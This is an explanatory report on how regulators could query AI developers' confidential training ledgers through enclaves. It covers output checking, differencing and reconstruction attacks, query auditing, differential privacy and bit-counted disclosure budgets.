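Even if the hardware is sound and the query is correct, attestation shows only which code ran. Asad and colleagues state that the measurement covers the software at launch, and the ledger arrives afterwards. The enclave could record a fingerprint of the ledger, but that would not show whether the ledger's contents are true. Google's analytics system has the same limitation. Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that it does not stop somebody from feeding in invented records.

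Evaluators have some protection against this. If Google had loaded a different model from the one it sells, the evaluators could in principle have compared its responses with those of the public version. A regulator has no public version of a developer's job ledger to compare with.

An enclave therefore wouldn't catch a developer that relabelled an oversized run B as an evaluation before loading the ledger. The regulator would send its nonce and receive a fresh report with a genuine signature and the right fingerprint for its query. The approved code would run correctly on the mislabelled ledger and return a figure below the EU threshold. The regulator might even trust this figure more than a signed statement from the developer.

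## How a single result is checked before it leaves

An enclave hides the records while a query runs, but the result has to leave, and it can reveal confidential information. Statistical offices and health services that let researchers analyse confidential data manage this risk through output checking. Researchers work inside a secure system, called a trusted research environment, and staff check every table, chart or model for possible disclosures before it leaves. The Government Analysis Function's *An introduction to Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* (2026), guidance for people who produce official statistics in the UK, explains that a disclosure occurs when someone learns something new about another person or organisation from released data.

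By that definition, any useful answer to a regulator is a disclosure. A more suitable test, from the *UN Handbook on Privacy-Preserving Computation Techniques* (2023), is whether results reveal more than the suppliers of the data allow. But a developer under investigation might allow nothing, so the law or a referee would have to decide what a result may reveal.

### Minimum counts and dominance

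The simplest rule sets a minimum number of contributors to each figure. If a village has one baker, the average pay of its bakers is that baker's pay, and if it has two, each can work out what the other earns. According to *The SACRO guide to statistical output checking* (Ritchie, 2023), three is the only minimum with a clear statistical justification, but most organisations use 5 or 10 to leave a margin for error. Northern Ireland's health data service, HBS (2026), requires 10, as does Statistics Netherlands in its *Guidelines for microdata environment output* (2026). Statistics Netherlands also makes researchers remove most zeros, because a zero can reveal something about everyone in a group.

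A minimum count doesn't help much if one contributor is far larger than the others, so there are also dominance rules. At Statistics Netherlands, the largest company or institution may not supply more than 50% of a total. Its guidelines give an example in which 23 companies together invest €389 million, but one of them accounts for €234 million, or 60%, so the researcher can't take that total out.

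Ritchie describes two other common tests:

- The N-K rule adds up the few largest contributors and compares them with the total. For example, the two largest might have to supply less than 90%.
- The p-ratio leaves out the two largest contributors, adds up the rest and divides by the largest. The answer might have to be more than 10%. This protects the largest contributor from the second largest, which can subtract its own figure from the total and is then uncertain only about the small contributors.

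The two tests can give different results. Ritchie gives an example with 20 values ranging from £4 to £2,301. The 18 smallest add up to about 13% of the largest, which passes the p-ratio test, but the two largest make up just over 90% of the total, which fails the N-K rule.

### Rules by type of statistic

Researchers use too many statistics for each one to have its own rule, so Ritchie sorts them into 14 groups by the risks they share and classes most groups as "safe" or "unsafe". Totals, averages, counts and maximum values are unsafe, so someone has to check each one against the data behind it. Regression coefficients are safe because their mathematical form mixes many records together.

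Even safe statistics, such as the standard deviation, need a minimum number of records. With only two training runs, the average and standard deviation of their sizes are enough to calculate both sizes exactly.

Many organisations treat these rules as rules of thumb. A researcher can ask for an exception if the result reveals nothing confidential and matters to the research, and if such requests are rare. Ritchie recommends that checkers release a result unless they can describe a plausible chain of events that leads to harm. A checker who demands proof that nothing could go wrong can always think of another possible problem.

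Output checking assumes that researchers act in good faith. Ritchie says it isn't meant to catch a researcher who deliberately disguises a result, because it probably can't, and that it relies on other safeguards to keep such people out.

### ACRO and SACRO

Checking takes skilled staff, and there are too few of them. SACRO's *Consensus Statement on the use of Automation when Checking the Disclosure Risk* (2023) reports that two people typically check each output, and that some facilities take ten days to clear results even though each check should take minutes. HBS allows itself up to 20 working days for most outputs.

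SACRO, a publicly funded UK project, built software to speed up the checking of results. *A Multi-Language Toolkit for the Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs* (Preen, Albashir and colleagues, 2022) describes its two parts. ACRO is a package that the researcher uses during the analysis, and the SACRO viewer is a program for the staff who check the results.

ACRO works by intercepting commands. A researcher who would normally type a command to make a table types the same command with "acro" in front of it. ACRO makes the table and tests each cell as it does so. It covers tables, histograms, survival analyses and common regressions, and there are versions for the statistics packages R and Stata. By default it requires:

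- at least 10 contributors to each cell of a table
- less than 90% of a total from the two largest contributors
- a p-ratio of at least 10%
- at least 10 residual degrees of freedom in a regression, roughly the number of records minus the number of quantities that the regression estimates.

The organisation that holds the data can change these numbers in a settings file. ACRO also blocks maximum and minimum values for subgroups, and flags negative or missing values for a person to review. It can blank out cells that fail, but only if the researcher turns this on.

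ACRO gives each output a status of pass, fail or review. When the researcher finishes, it asks for a reason for any failed output that the researcher still wants. The viewer then shows the checker each output, with the failing cells in red and the researcher's comments alongside. The checker approves or rejects it, and the software keeps a record.

People still make every decision, including on outputs that pass, because a pass means only that the output met the minimum tests. They also judge exceptions and anything ACRO doesn't support, such as most charts. ACRO does not compare one table with another, so it would miss a secret that someone could work out by subtracting one from the other. Preen and colleagues explain that organisations often lack clear rules for such comparisons, and that ACRO checks each result only as the researcher produces it. Statistics Netherlands' checkers don't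 make these comparisons either, and leave them to the researcher.

### Why the standard rules would block the compute total

As written, the compute query uses a plain loop instead of a command that ACRO intercepts, so ACRO would not test it and the result would reach the checker as an unsupported output. If the regulator rewrote the query to produce a table of totals for each model, the table would fail every test.

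| Rule | Requirement | Result for the compute total |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum count | At least 10 contributors | 2 runs |
| N-K rule | Two largest supply less than 90% | 100% |
| P-ratio | The rest add up to at least 10% of the largest | 0%, because there are no others |
| Statistics Netherlands' dominance rule | Largest supplies no more than 50% | 78%, from run A |

A checker who followed these rules would suppress the one figure the regulator needs. Asking for an exception wouldn't help much, because the total does reveal something confidential and the regulator would need the same exception for every developer.

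The rules fail here because they are designed to hide individuals among many others. A researcher studying pay wants to know about bakers in general, so losing one baker's figure does little harm, but the regulator wants to know about one particular company. Statistics Netherlands bans figures about a single institution, even anonymous ones, and every row in the developer's ledger belongs to the same institution.

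The rules can also let through a figure that the developer badly wants to protect. A developer's secrets are often totals and averages, the kind of figure that output checking is designed to release. Suppose a query asks for average utilisation across the developer's 384 million readings. The average would pass ACRO's tests because it covers far more than 10 readings and none of them dominates. But the answer, 35%, would be valuable to a competitor.

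### Result types that fit

A better approach is to restrict the form of the answer to what the regulator needs for its decision. Four types of result would cover many questions about training records:

| Result type | Example question | Answer for the invented developer | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Is the total above 10^25 FLOP? | No | 1 bit |
| Range | Which of four ranges is the total in? | 5 × 10^24 to 10^25 | 2 bits |
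| Pass or fail | Does every job have a utilisation entry? | Pass | 1 bit |
| List of exceptions | Which jobs have no stated purpose? | None | About 20 bits for each six-digit code |

A bit is the amount of information in one yes-or-no answer. The last column applies even to a malicious query, because a program that can return only one of four answers can't convey more than two bits, whatever it computes. The developer could therefore accept a query with redacted code more easily if the result had a fixed form.

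*Privacy-Friendly Cohort Determination* (2026) applies this reasoning to advertising. It proposes having a machine learning model in a web browser guess a visitor's profession, and assumes that nobody can vouch for the model. A small, reviewed program accepts only a label in a fixed format from the model, sometimes swaps it at random for another, and sends out at most one label per website each week. By the paper's calculation, the label can leak at most about 5.3 bits per website per week, so leaking an 18-bit fingerprint of the browser through one website would take more than three weeks.

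Limiting the size of a result doesn't control which secret it leaks. A malicious query could return "below" whenever run B's utilisation was over 30%, which would reveal one fact about that run and give the regulator a meaningless answer to its real question. So someone the developer trusts should still read the query's code if possible. Repeated queries could also leak much more than one bit in total.

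Lists of exceptions, meaning jobs that broke a rule, need the most care. The regulator would receive a code number for each of these jobs and could ask the developer to explain the job, while the developer kept the key that links codes to jobs. If the codes were sequential, a high one would suggest roughly how many jobs the developer had run. Random codes, new for each query, would prevent this.

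Restricting the answer also makes mistakes harder to notice. Recording utilisation as 35 instead of 0.35 gave an obviously wrong total, but a yes-or-no query would have returned "above", which looks plausible. The regulator could reduce this risk by requesting its diagnostics as pass-or-fail checks, such as whether every job's utilisation is between 0 and 1.

The four ranges in the table (below 5 × 10^24, 5 × 10^24 to 10^25, 10^25 to 2 × 10^25, and above 2 × 10^25) could also determine when the regulator gets more detail. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so a total in either middle range is too close to the 10^25 threshold to show which side it falls on. The rules could then entitle the regulator to the total itself, to two or three significant figures. The invented developer would have to disclose its total because it is in a middle range, but a company with a model far below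 the threshold would not.

### Results that carry more than they seem to

Some results contain information that a checker wouldn't notice by looking at them.

A regulator might want a language model to read thousands of job descriptions and identify which jobs were really evaluations. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) warns that a generative model can leak its inputs through its answers, for instance by paraphrasing them, even when it runs in an enclave. Its remedy is a module that monitors the answers and rewords any it flags as sensitive. A regulator would be safer having the model choose from a fixed list, such as "training", "evaluation" and "unclear".

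**Fitted models.** A query could train a small model on the ledger and return it. Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026) note in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* that a simple regression is only a few summary statistics, whereas a large model can retain details of individual records. Checkers can attack a model to see whether it reveals its training data, using software the SACRO team maintains, AI-SDC's *SACRO-ML* (2026). A successful attack is evidence of a leak, but a failed one shows only that this particular attack didn't work. In an example from Brännvall and colleagues, a test that wrongly flags one record in a thousand would be expected to flag one of 1,000 records by chance, so a few real leaks might not stand out. A regulator could avoid these problems by not accepting fitted models as results, since questions about legal limits rarely need them.

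If a query reports a share of jobs as 0.7142857, the true figure is almost certainly 5 out of 7 or an equivalent fraction such as 10 out of 14. Ritchie notes that when a statistic is calculated from a few values, each from a short list of possibilities, enough decimal places can reveal every value exactly. Rounding to two or three significant figures prevents most of this, and leaves anyone writing a dishonest query few digits in which to hide other figures.

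Ritchie warns that charts in SVG, a common image format, contain the exact values behind each point. Statistics Netherlands accepts charts only as ordinary image files, and bans spreadsheets with pivot tables or hidden rows, columns or tabs.

**Error messages.** When a program crashes, its error message often includes the value that caused the problem, which could be the code name of an unreleased model. The clean room should replace the message with a number from a fixed list. This makes debugging harder for the regulator, which is another reason to have realistic mock data.

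The UN handbook lists query timings among the clues people can use to work out confidential data. A query could be written to run for an hour if one job exceeded a certain size and for a minute if it didn't. Releasing every result a fixed time after its query starts, late enough for any permitted query to finish, would hide the difference.

*Privacy-Preserving Secret Shared Computations using MapReduce* (2018) shows that the number of rows in a result reveals how many records matched, even if the rows are unreadable. Adding fake rows until every result is the same length prevents this. For example, a list of exceptions could always have 20 entries, with fake codes in the unused places. The regulator would need a way to recognise the fakes, such as a key that the enclave sends only to the regulator, so that it could count the exceptions while anyone else who saw the result could not.

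Fixing a result's format, length and release time therefore blocks most of these channels without anyone having to spot the hidden content. The answers to some legitimate questions wouldn't fit these limits, so those questions would have to go to a human checker.

### AI reviewers

Wagh and colleagues suggested having a language model check submitted code. *ReLEAF* (Ito, Hsu and Ogata, 2026) tested a version of this at Kyoto University with school data and a system modelled on PySyft. Researchers explored artificial data that resembled the real records, then submitted code to confirm their findings on the real records. An expert in disclosure reviewed every request.

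By the last of three trials, the criteria covered three areas:

- Technical: one self-contained function, with no network connections and no writing to disk, that finishes within 10 minutes and returns a file of at most 10 megabytes.
- Disclosure: no individual records, maximum or minimum values, or charts with a mark for each person, and numbers rounded to, for example, three significant figures.
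- Validity: results ready for publication and relevant to the stated project.

In the first trial, three language models each judged every request from four graduate students. The students didn't understand how the models reached their verdicts, and several went with the majority. Ito and colleagues replaced the panel with an optional chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which six researchers could question about its objections. It repeatedly rejected one researcher's analysis because of small groups, but the human expert approved it. The researcher said that the chatbot was sometimes too confident. Researchers submitted about half of the 40 requests in the chatbot trial without using the chatbot, and the expert rejected 11.

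For the third trial, with 90 undergraduates, Ito and colleagues let the chatbot answer "unsure". The expert rejected only 13 of 203 requests, but the chatbot had approved one that was clearly disclosive, a table of students grouped by how many weeks they had been active. The test scores for small groups were blank, but the table still showed that exactly one student was in the least active group. A table of training jobs grouped by utilisation could single out run B in the same way.

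In the study, the AI mainly helped people prepare requests, which may partly explain the low rejection rate in the third trial. It didn't replace any human review. The expert finished most reviews within 30 minutes in the second trial and within 10 minutes in the third. Some of that time was saved by not reading the code closely when the labels made the output easy to understand. Ito and colleagues acknowledge that someone could exploit this by putting false labels on a confidential chart. A regulator and a developer who distrust each other could not take that shortcut.

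The study is small and had only one human reviewer, so it doesn't show how often two experts would disagree. The chatbot had no examples of past decisions, and a newer model with examples might do better. For now, the evidence supports using an AI reviewer to catch obvious problems before submission, with a person making the decision.

### Who should do the checking

In a trusted research environment, the organisation that holds the data checks the results. Here that would be the developer, which could abuse the role in several ways.

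A developer that checks the outputs could stall. If it took the 20 working days that HBS allows, checking the outputs of a query that went through four versions would take 16 weeks. It could also respond to every argument for release by raising another hypothetical risk, or insist on the standard minimum count, which its two-run ledger could never meet. And because it would see each answer before the regulator does, it would have time to prepare an explanation for a bad one.

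Rounding can hide a breach of a threshold more subtly. With the enlarged run B, the developer's true total was 1.134 × 10^25 FLOP. Rounded to one significant figure, it becomes 1 × 10^25, which does not exceed the EU threshold. The developer could say it rounded the figure only to protect its secrets. Reporting a range that spans the threshold would also hide whether the total exceeded it. The rounding rules and the edges of each range therefore have to be fixed before the query runs.

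If the regulator's own staff checked the results, they would already have seen any result they decided to withhold from the regulator.

Software could check the standard result types without either side seeing the results. A short program in the enclave, which both sides had read, would confirm that the result was one of the permitted answers and release it. Other results would go to the independent referee, ideally with two people checking them, as is usual in research. The referee would have the developer's list of sensitive figures, but the developer would not decide what was released. Brännvall and colleagues similarly recommend that when AI models are tested before release, the tester should be independent of whoever decides on the release. They note that a company that chooses its own tests has a conflict of interest.

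The referee should also consider who will receive the result. The European Commission can receive more than the public because it has a duty of confidentiality. The result needs a second check before the regulator publishes it. Suppose a cloud company hosted run B and knows that it took 1.764 × 10^24 FLOP. If the regulator published the developer's total of 8.064 × 10^24 FLOP, the cloud company could subtract run B and learn the size of run A.

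## How many harmless answers add up to a secret, and how to limit them

A regulator that can send several queries can work out the size of run A without a cloud company's inside knowledge of run B, because it can ask the clean room for both numbers in the subtraction. Each answer can pass every check on its own and still reveal a secret when someone combines it with another.

### Subtracting one answer from another

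The simplest way to combine answers is differencing, which means subtracting one total from another. Suppose the regulator asks for the invented developer's total and receives 8.06 × 10^24 FLOP, rounded to three significant figures. It then asks for the total without run A and receives 1.76 × 10^24. The difference, 6.30 × 10^24, is the size of run A. Rounding doesn't hide this figure, because run A makes up most of the total.

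The developer could insist that every query cover at least 10 jobs, which would block the second question because it covers only run B. But if the ledger also lists 300 evaluation jobs, the regulator can ask for the compute of all 302 jobs, and then of every job except run A. Both queries pass the rule, and the difference is still run A's compute. Statisticians call such a series of queries a tracker. Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer (2018), in *The future of statistical disclosure control*, report that an attacker can build one for any group of records without much effort. OpenDP's *cs208 annotated bibliography* lists a real case, a differencing attack on Israeli census data that Ziv described in 2013.

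A stricter rule could refuse any two queries that cover almost the same jobs. The regulator could get around that rule too, by asking for the total and then, over exactly the same jobs, for the total with run B's hours counted twice. The answers are 8.06 × 10^24 and 9.83 × 10^24, so run B took about 1.77 × 10^24. *Statistical Privacy* (Breutigam and Reischuk, 2025), a mathematical study of what answers reveal about single records, points out that even a slight change in one record's weight is enough if the answers are exact. It therefore considers only queries that treat every record alike.

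### Narrowing a figure with yes-or-no questions

A threshold question reveals at most one bit, which makes it look like the safest kind of query. But the regulator can ask it again with a different threshold. Suppose it knows that the developer's total is between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. It asks whether the total is above the halfway point, 5.5 × 10^24, and the answer is yes. It asks about 7.75 × 10^24 (yes) and 8.875 × 10^24 (no), and continues to halve whatever range is left. After ten answers the width of the range is

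9 × 10^24 ÷ 2^10 ≈ 8.8 × 10^21 FLOP.

The regulator now knows that the total is between about 8.058 × 10^24 and 8.066 × 10^24. It has little use for this precision, but a competitor could use it. A competitor who also knew the type of chip and the 6.4 million accelerator-hours, perhaps from a cloud bill, could divide the total by the most those chips could have done in that time and find that average utilisation was between 34.97% and 35.01%.

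The same method works on percentages. The regulator could ask what percentage of jobs ran at 30% utilisation or more, then 31%, then 32%. Breutigam and Reischuk note that the answers to a series of such questions form a histogram, from which the asker can estimate the average or median as closely as they like.

### Rebuilding a whole table

Counts can give away entire columns of a table. Suppose the developer's inventory lists four datasets and marks each one as containing licensed news articles or not. The regulator asks for three counts and gets the same answer each time:

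- Of datasets 1, 2 and 3, one contains licensed news.
- Of datasets 2 and 4, one does.
- Of datasets 1 and 4, one does.

Datasets 1 and 2 must have the same mark, because each has the opposite mark to dataset 4. If both contained licensed news, the first count would be at least two. So neither does, and datasets 3 and 4 do. Three counts have revealed all four marks, though none was about a single dataset. The puzzle comes from *Query Auditing*, lecture slides by the computer scientist Vitaly Shmatikov. *Query Auditing* adds that if the marks could be any number, instead of only 0 or 1, the counts would have many solutions and no mark would be certain.

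In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that this kind of reconstruction works even when the answers are slightly wrong. In their set-up, a table has n records, each holding a 0 or a 1, and the asker can request the number of 1s in any subset. The system adds a limited error to each answer. According to *The Power of Linear Reconstruction Attacks* (2012), if the errors grow more slowly than the square root of n, the asker can recover almost all of the records from the answers to on the order of n log n random subset questions.

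For a ledger with 10,000 jobs, the square root of n is 100. Errors of a few jobs in each count are far smaller than that, so they would give no lasting protection against someone who could ask some 100,000 questions. These figures are only a rough guide, because the theorem describes how the quantities grow. One approved program could return thousands of counts in a single table, so a regulator would not have to submit each question by hand.

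The attack uses ordinary optimisation. A program looks for a value between 0 and 1 for every record so that together the values fit all the noisy answers as closely as possible, then rounds each value to 0 or 1. *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (2018) describes such an attack on Diffix, a real query system that adds noise to its answers. At first the attackers needed a complete list of the customer numbers in the database, but they later used the same technique to find which numbers were present. In simulations with up to 2,950 queries, the attack's accuracy depended on the size of the database, the amount of noise and the number of queries.

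According to *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025), Dinur and Nissim's theorem doesn't mean that every database can be uniquely reconstructed. The theorem also assumes that the asker can choose subsets freely, so the attack would not work on a template that returned one total for one model and didn't let the asker choose which jobs to count.

Even so, the theorem leaves few ways to protect a system that takes free-form questions. According to Dwork and Nissim's *Privacy-Preserving Datamining on Vertically Partitioned Databases*, either the number of queries stays well below the number of records, or the system needs so much noise that the database becomes almost useless. *Differential privacy and noisy confidentiality concepts for European population statistics* (2020) concludes from the same work that, in practice, the variance of the noise has to rise with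 the number of answers unless someone fixes that number in advance.

### Refusing the answer that completes a secret

In query auditing, a program (the auditor) checks each new answer before release and refuses it if, combined with earlier answers, it would reveal something forbidden. For example, after releasing the total for both runs, the auditor would refuse to release the total without run A, because subtracting one from the other gives run A's figure.

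Refusing a query can itself reveal the secret. Shmatikov's slides include an example by Nissim, which also works with training runs. The regulator knows that three runs have a combined size of 15 units. It asks for the size of the largest run and is refused. An answer of 7 would have been harmless, because the regulator wouldn't know which run it belonged to. Only an answer of 5 would have revealed a particular run's size, since the three runs must then all be equal. The regulator can therefore infer from the refusal that each run is exactly 5 units.

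The leak arises because the auditor looked at the true answer before deciding whether to refuse. Krishnaram Kenthapadi, Nina Mishra and Nissim proposed a remedy in 2005 called simulatable auditing. The auditor may base its decision only on the questions so far, the answers already released and the new question. The regulator has all of these too, so it could run the same calculation and predict the decision. It therefore learns nothing about the records from a refusal.

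In the example, a simulatable auditor would check whether giving the largest size would be revealing for any three sizes that add up to 15. It would be for 5, 5 and 5, so the auditor would refuse to answer, whatever the real sizes are. If the runs were actually 1, 4 and 10 units, it would withhold a harmless answer from the regulator.

This caution can become extreme when values have a known minimum and maximum, as utilisation does. If the utilisation figures of two jobs add up to 200%, both must be 100%. Almost any question about a sum has some possible answer that would reveal individual values, so an auditor that refused whenever this could happen would refuse nearly everything. A more practical auditor would refuse only if a revealing answer was reasonably likely, and somebody would have to decide what counts as likely.

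Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer mention two further problems with restricting queries. Keeping track of everything that people have already asked takes computing power, and several people can collude by each asking a harmless part of a revealing series. Regulators may do this without meaning any harm. If the European Commission asked for the total, a US state asked for the total without run A, and the two later shared their answers, they could work out run A's figure without either having broken a rule. The ledger therefore has to hold a single history of every authority's questions.

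Free-form code makes auditing harder still. Auditing software can compare two filled-in copies of one template because it can identify the rows each covers, but it generally can't determine what two arbitrary Python programs have in common. A person would have to compare each new program with all the earlier ones. For a regulator, auditing is more useful as a check on templates than as a general defence.

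### Adding noise

Differential privacy adds enough random noise to each answer to limit what any combination of answers can reveal about a single record, instead of tracking which answers combine into a secret. LinkedIn used it in the Christchurch Call pilots.

The definition compares two databases, D and D′, which are identical except for one record. A randomised program M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

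Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

In words, the number ε (epsilon) limits how much changing one record can affect the likelihood of any result. At ε = 0.1, a result can become at most about 10.5% more likely, and at ε = 1, at most about 2.7 times as likely. The small number δ allows for rare exceptions and is zero in the simplest version.

Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, the journal version of a 2006 paper, show how much noise to add. It depends on the query's sensitivity, which is the most that the true answer could change if one record changed. The usual method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, a symmetrical distribution with a sharp peak at zero, and sets its scale by

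noise scale = sensitivity ÷ ε.

The scale is also the average size of the error, and 95% of errors are smaller than three times the scale. The formula follows from the shape of the distribution, in which the probability density of a result x is proportional to e^(−|x − true answer| ÷ scale). If one record changes, the true answer moves by at most the sensitivity, so the density at x changes by a factor of at most e^(sensitivity ÷ scale). With the scale above, that maximum is e^ε.

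Anyone who can repeat a query can average out the noise in its answers. Suppose a count has a noise scale of 10, which gives a standard deviation of about 14. A regulator that ran the query 100 times and averaged the answers would cut that to about 1.4. The composition rule accounts for this by adding up the ε of every answer. At ε = 0.1 each, the 100 answers together have an ε of 10. Because e^10 is about 22,000, that is a very weak privacy guarantee.

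A privacy budget turns the composition rule into a limit. OpenDP's *lecture 7 composition* describes how this works. The data owner sets a total ε, and the system subtracts each query's share before answering and refuses any query that needs more than is left. Unlike the refusal in Nissim's example, this one leaks nothing about the data, because it depends only on how much ε earlier queries have used. A regulator that wants k answers can give each one ε ÷ k, so each answer becomes less accurate as k grows.

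### Where noise works and where it doesn't

Suppose the regulator asks how many training documents a filter flagged as containing personal information, and the true count is 250,000. Adding or removing one document changes the count by 1, so the sensitivity is 1. At ε = 0.1 the noise scale is 10, and the answer will almost always be within 30 or so of the truth. If the regulator wanted 1,000 counts from the same total ε of 0.1, the noise scale for each would rise to 10,000. That is 4% of the true count in this example, which might still be accurate enough.

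Suppose the regulator asks for the developer's total compute and wants to protect each training run. Removing run A changes the total by 6.30 × 10^24 FLOP, so the sensitivity is at least that. At ε = 1, which is ten times looser than in the document example, the noise scale is 6.30 × 10^24, while the true total is 8.064 × 10^24. The noisy total would have about a 37% chance of exceeding the EU threshold of 10^25, even though the true total is below it, and about a 14% chance of being negative. To reduce the noise scale to 1% of the total, ε would have to be about 78. The factor e^ε would then be around 10^34, so the guarantee would give no meaningful protection.

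In practice the noise would have to be larger still. People who use a noisy answer normally know its noise scale, so if the developer based the scale on its actual largest run, those people could work out the size of run A from it. The scale has to be based on a fixed cap on the size of any run, such as 10^25 FLOP.

The developer could keep the total accurate by adding only enough noise to hide one accelerator's reading for a single minute. An accelerator at full speed performs 6 × 10^16 FLOP in a minute, so that much noise would be far too small to notice in the total.

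| Query | Protected record | Sensitivity | ε | Noise scale | True answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged documents | One document | 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 250,000 |
| Total compute | One training run | At least 6.30 × 10^24 | 1 | At least 6.30 × 10^24 | 8.064 × 10^24 |
| Total compute | One accelerator for one minute | 6 × 10^16 | 1 | 6 × 10^16 | 8.064 × 10^24 |

The last row satisfies the definition and gives an accurate answer, but nobody needs to keep one accelerator-minute secret. The developer's real secrets, such as its average utilisation, are properties of all the records together, and differential privacy is designed to reveal such properties. NIST describes differential privacy as a way to quantify the risk to individuals whose information appears in a dataset.

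Suppose a developer trained a model on 10 billion documents, 3 billion of them computer code, and regards the 30% share as a trade secret. Adding noise with a scale of 10 to a count of the code documents protects each document but still reveals the share to about eight decimal places. Treating the company's entire inventory as one record would hide the share, along with everything the regulator might legitimately want to know.

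Breutigam and Reischuk argue that differential privacy usually requires more noise than necessary, because it assumes an attacker who knows every record except one. They find that less distortion is enough to stop a weaker attacker, who knows only the distribution the records come from. Their result would not help a developer with two training runs, since a cloud company that hosted run B does know every record except one. They also analyze only single queries, leaving series of queries to later work.

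Differential privacy is still the right tool for queries about people, such as counts of personal documents or user conversations in the training data. But the developer should not add the noise, because it could return the same number every time, or add a thousand times too much noise, and still satisfy the definition of differential privacy. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) therefore assumes that the regulator or a trusted service runs the noise program or can verify it. A secure enclave running noise code that both sides had read would meet that condition.

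### How a developer can exploit an uneven budget

Burnat and Davidson model a regulator with a fixed total of ε to divide among statistics about the harm an AI system does, such as how much more often a screening tool wrongly rejects members of one group. The regulator also has limited staff to follow up the results. It announces how it will divide both, and the developer then chooses which harms to reduce. The developer wants to reduce the harm that the audit is likely to detect, at the lowest cost, so it puts less effort into whatever the regulator measures poorly.

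In one worked example, three harms are equally large, but the regulator considers one of them three times as important as each of the others. If it splits its staff and ε evenly, the developer reduces each harm by about 16%. If it gives the most important harm 60% of the staff and 80% of the ε, the developer reduces that harm by about 31% and the other two by 5% each. Burnat and Davidson want the regulator to minimise the remaining harm, weighted by its importance and by how poorly the audit observes it. Under the uneven split, this measure falls by about 17%.

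These figures come from a mathematical model with invented inputs, and Burnat and Davidson say their motivating examples are not evidence that anyone runs AI audits this way yet. But their argument also applies to training records. If a developer knew that the regulator had set aside most of its budget for checking compute and very little for checking where the data came from, it would have less reason to be careful about the data. The regulator could keep the split secret, but the developer might work it out from the queries it saw.

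### A budget counted in bits

Since noise doesn't protect company-wide secrets, the regulator and the developer could limit the total information the answers reveal. A yes-or-no answer has two possible values, so k of them have 2^k possible sequences and can reveal at most k bits. The answers stay exact, and the limit holds for any kind of secret, including utilisation and the data mix. It also holds when each question depends on the previous answer, as in the narrowing example. Ten threshold answers reveal at most 10 bits. A total between 10^24 and 10^25, given to three significant figures, has 900 possible values, or about 9.8 bits of information, so the ten harmless-looking questions reveal about as much as handing over the total.

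Calculating how much a series of answers actually leaks is harder than calculating the most it could leak. Alvim (2011), in *Formal Approaches to Information Hiding*, shows that when secrets and outputs can influence each other over time, the standard model of a simple noisy channel doesn't apply, and a channel with memory and feedback is needed instead. Counting the possible answers gives the maximum without that mathematics, but it often overstates the actual leak.

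The count has to include everything the regulator can observe. If the clean room can answer yes, no or "refused", each question has three outcomes and can carry about 1.6 bits, so ten questions can carry almost 16. Error codes also add possible outcomes. Restricted result types make the counting easy, except for lists of exceptions, where 20 six-digit codes can carry about 400 bits. A separate, reviewed program in the enclave can reduce this by assigning the codes at random after the query has finished and padding every list to 20 entries with fakes. The regulator then learns only how many entries are real, a number from 0 to 20 that can carry about 4.4 bits.

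A plausible budget for a compute investigation might then look like this:

- 2 bits to place the total in one of four ranges.
- About 9 bits for the total to three significant figures, if it falls between 5 × 10^24 and 10^25.
- 5 bits for five pass-or-fail checks on the records.
- 4.4 bits for one list of exceptions.

This comes to a little over 20 bits. A developer far below the threshold would use only about half of that, because the regulator would never ask for its total.

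Limiting the number of queries would be simpler, but it protects much less if each answer can be long. *AuditLock* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) considers a statistical office that uses a protected sample of real records to test whether artificial data is good enough to publish. It finds that someone who can reuse the sample without restriction can reconstruct it. The number of queries needed depends on how precise the answers are, and one method needs only about half as many queries as there are records. A limit of 500 precise answers on a sample of 1,000 records might therefore protect nothing.

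Their remedy is to fix the analyses, the pass marks and the schedule before anyone opens the sample, and to choose any follow-ups from a list drawn up in advance. This is mainly to keep the statistics valid, but a regulator could use the same idea to limit leaks. It would write down its first query and what it would ask next after each possible answer. Before any query ran, a referee could add up the bits along the longest path through this plan, without showing the plan to the developer. Any unplanned question would need the referee's separate approval.

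### Who keeps count and who sets the limit

If the developer kept the tally, it could falsely claim that the regulator had used up its budget, and a regulator that kept the tally could understate how much it had used. Cheu and colleagues describe a better arrangement in Google's analytics system, where the enclave that holds the decryption keys also records how much of the budget each set of data has left. The system can require a program to update that record before the enclave releases the key to the program's final result. Anyone who wiped the record to start again would destroy the decryption keys too. The system also limits how many times it uses each upload in a result. A clean room for training records could keep its count of bits in the same way, with one count for all regulators.

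Deciding the size of the budget is harder. Burnat and Davidson assume that the data's owner, the regulator or an agreement between them has already set it. LinkedIn, as a volunteer, could reasonably set its own. But a developer under investigation would choose a budget close to zero, and a regulator would choose one so large that it never ran out. The law could set a standard budget for each type of investigation, perhaps starting from a list like the one above, with a referee to hear requests for more.

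The budget shouldn't reset every year for the same records, because the regulator still has the earlier answers. New training runs could get a new budget, as long as the new queries didn't also cover the old runs. The referee could also allow a larger budget for older records, since last year's utilisation figures are less useful to a competitor than this year's.

### When an investigation runs out

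An honest investigation could use up its budget quickly through mistakes. The compute query that took a plain average of the utilisation log returned 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and the corrected version returned 8.064 × 10^24. Together, the two answers used nearly 20 bits to establish one number. They also reveal more than the correct answer alone, because the gap between them shows how far aborted starts pull down the average, which hints at how often the developer's training jobs fail. Getting the mock data right therefore also helps save the budget.

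A reluctant developer could exploit this by keeping messy records, so that the regulator had to use up its bits on corrections. The rules could discourage that by not counting a query against the regulator's limit if it failed because the records broke the agreed format. The failed query would still reveal extra information, but the developer could have avoided that by keeping its records in order.

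If the budget runs out, the investigation shouldn't end, because otherwise a developer with something to hide would only have to hold out until then. The referee could grant a further allowance for a stated question, such as whether half of an enlarged run B was really evaluation. The regulator might have to show that the earlier answers had left the question open and that no query needing a smaller allowance would settle it.

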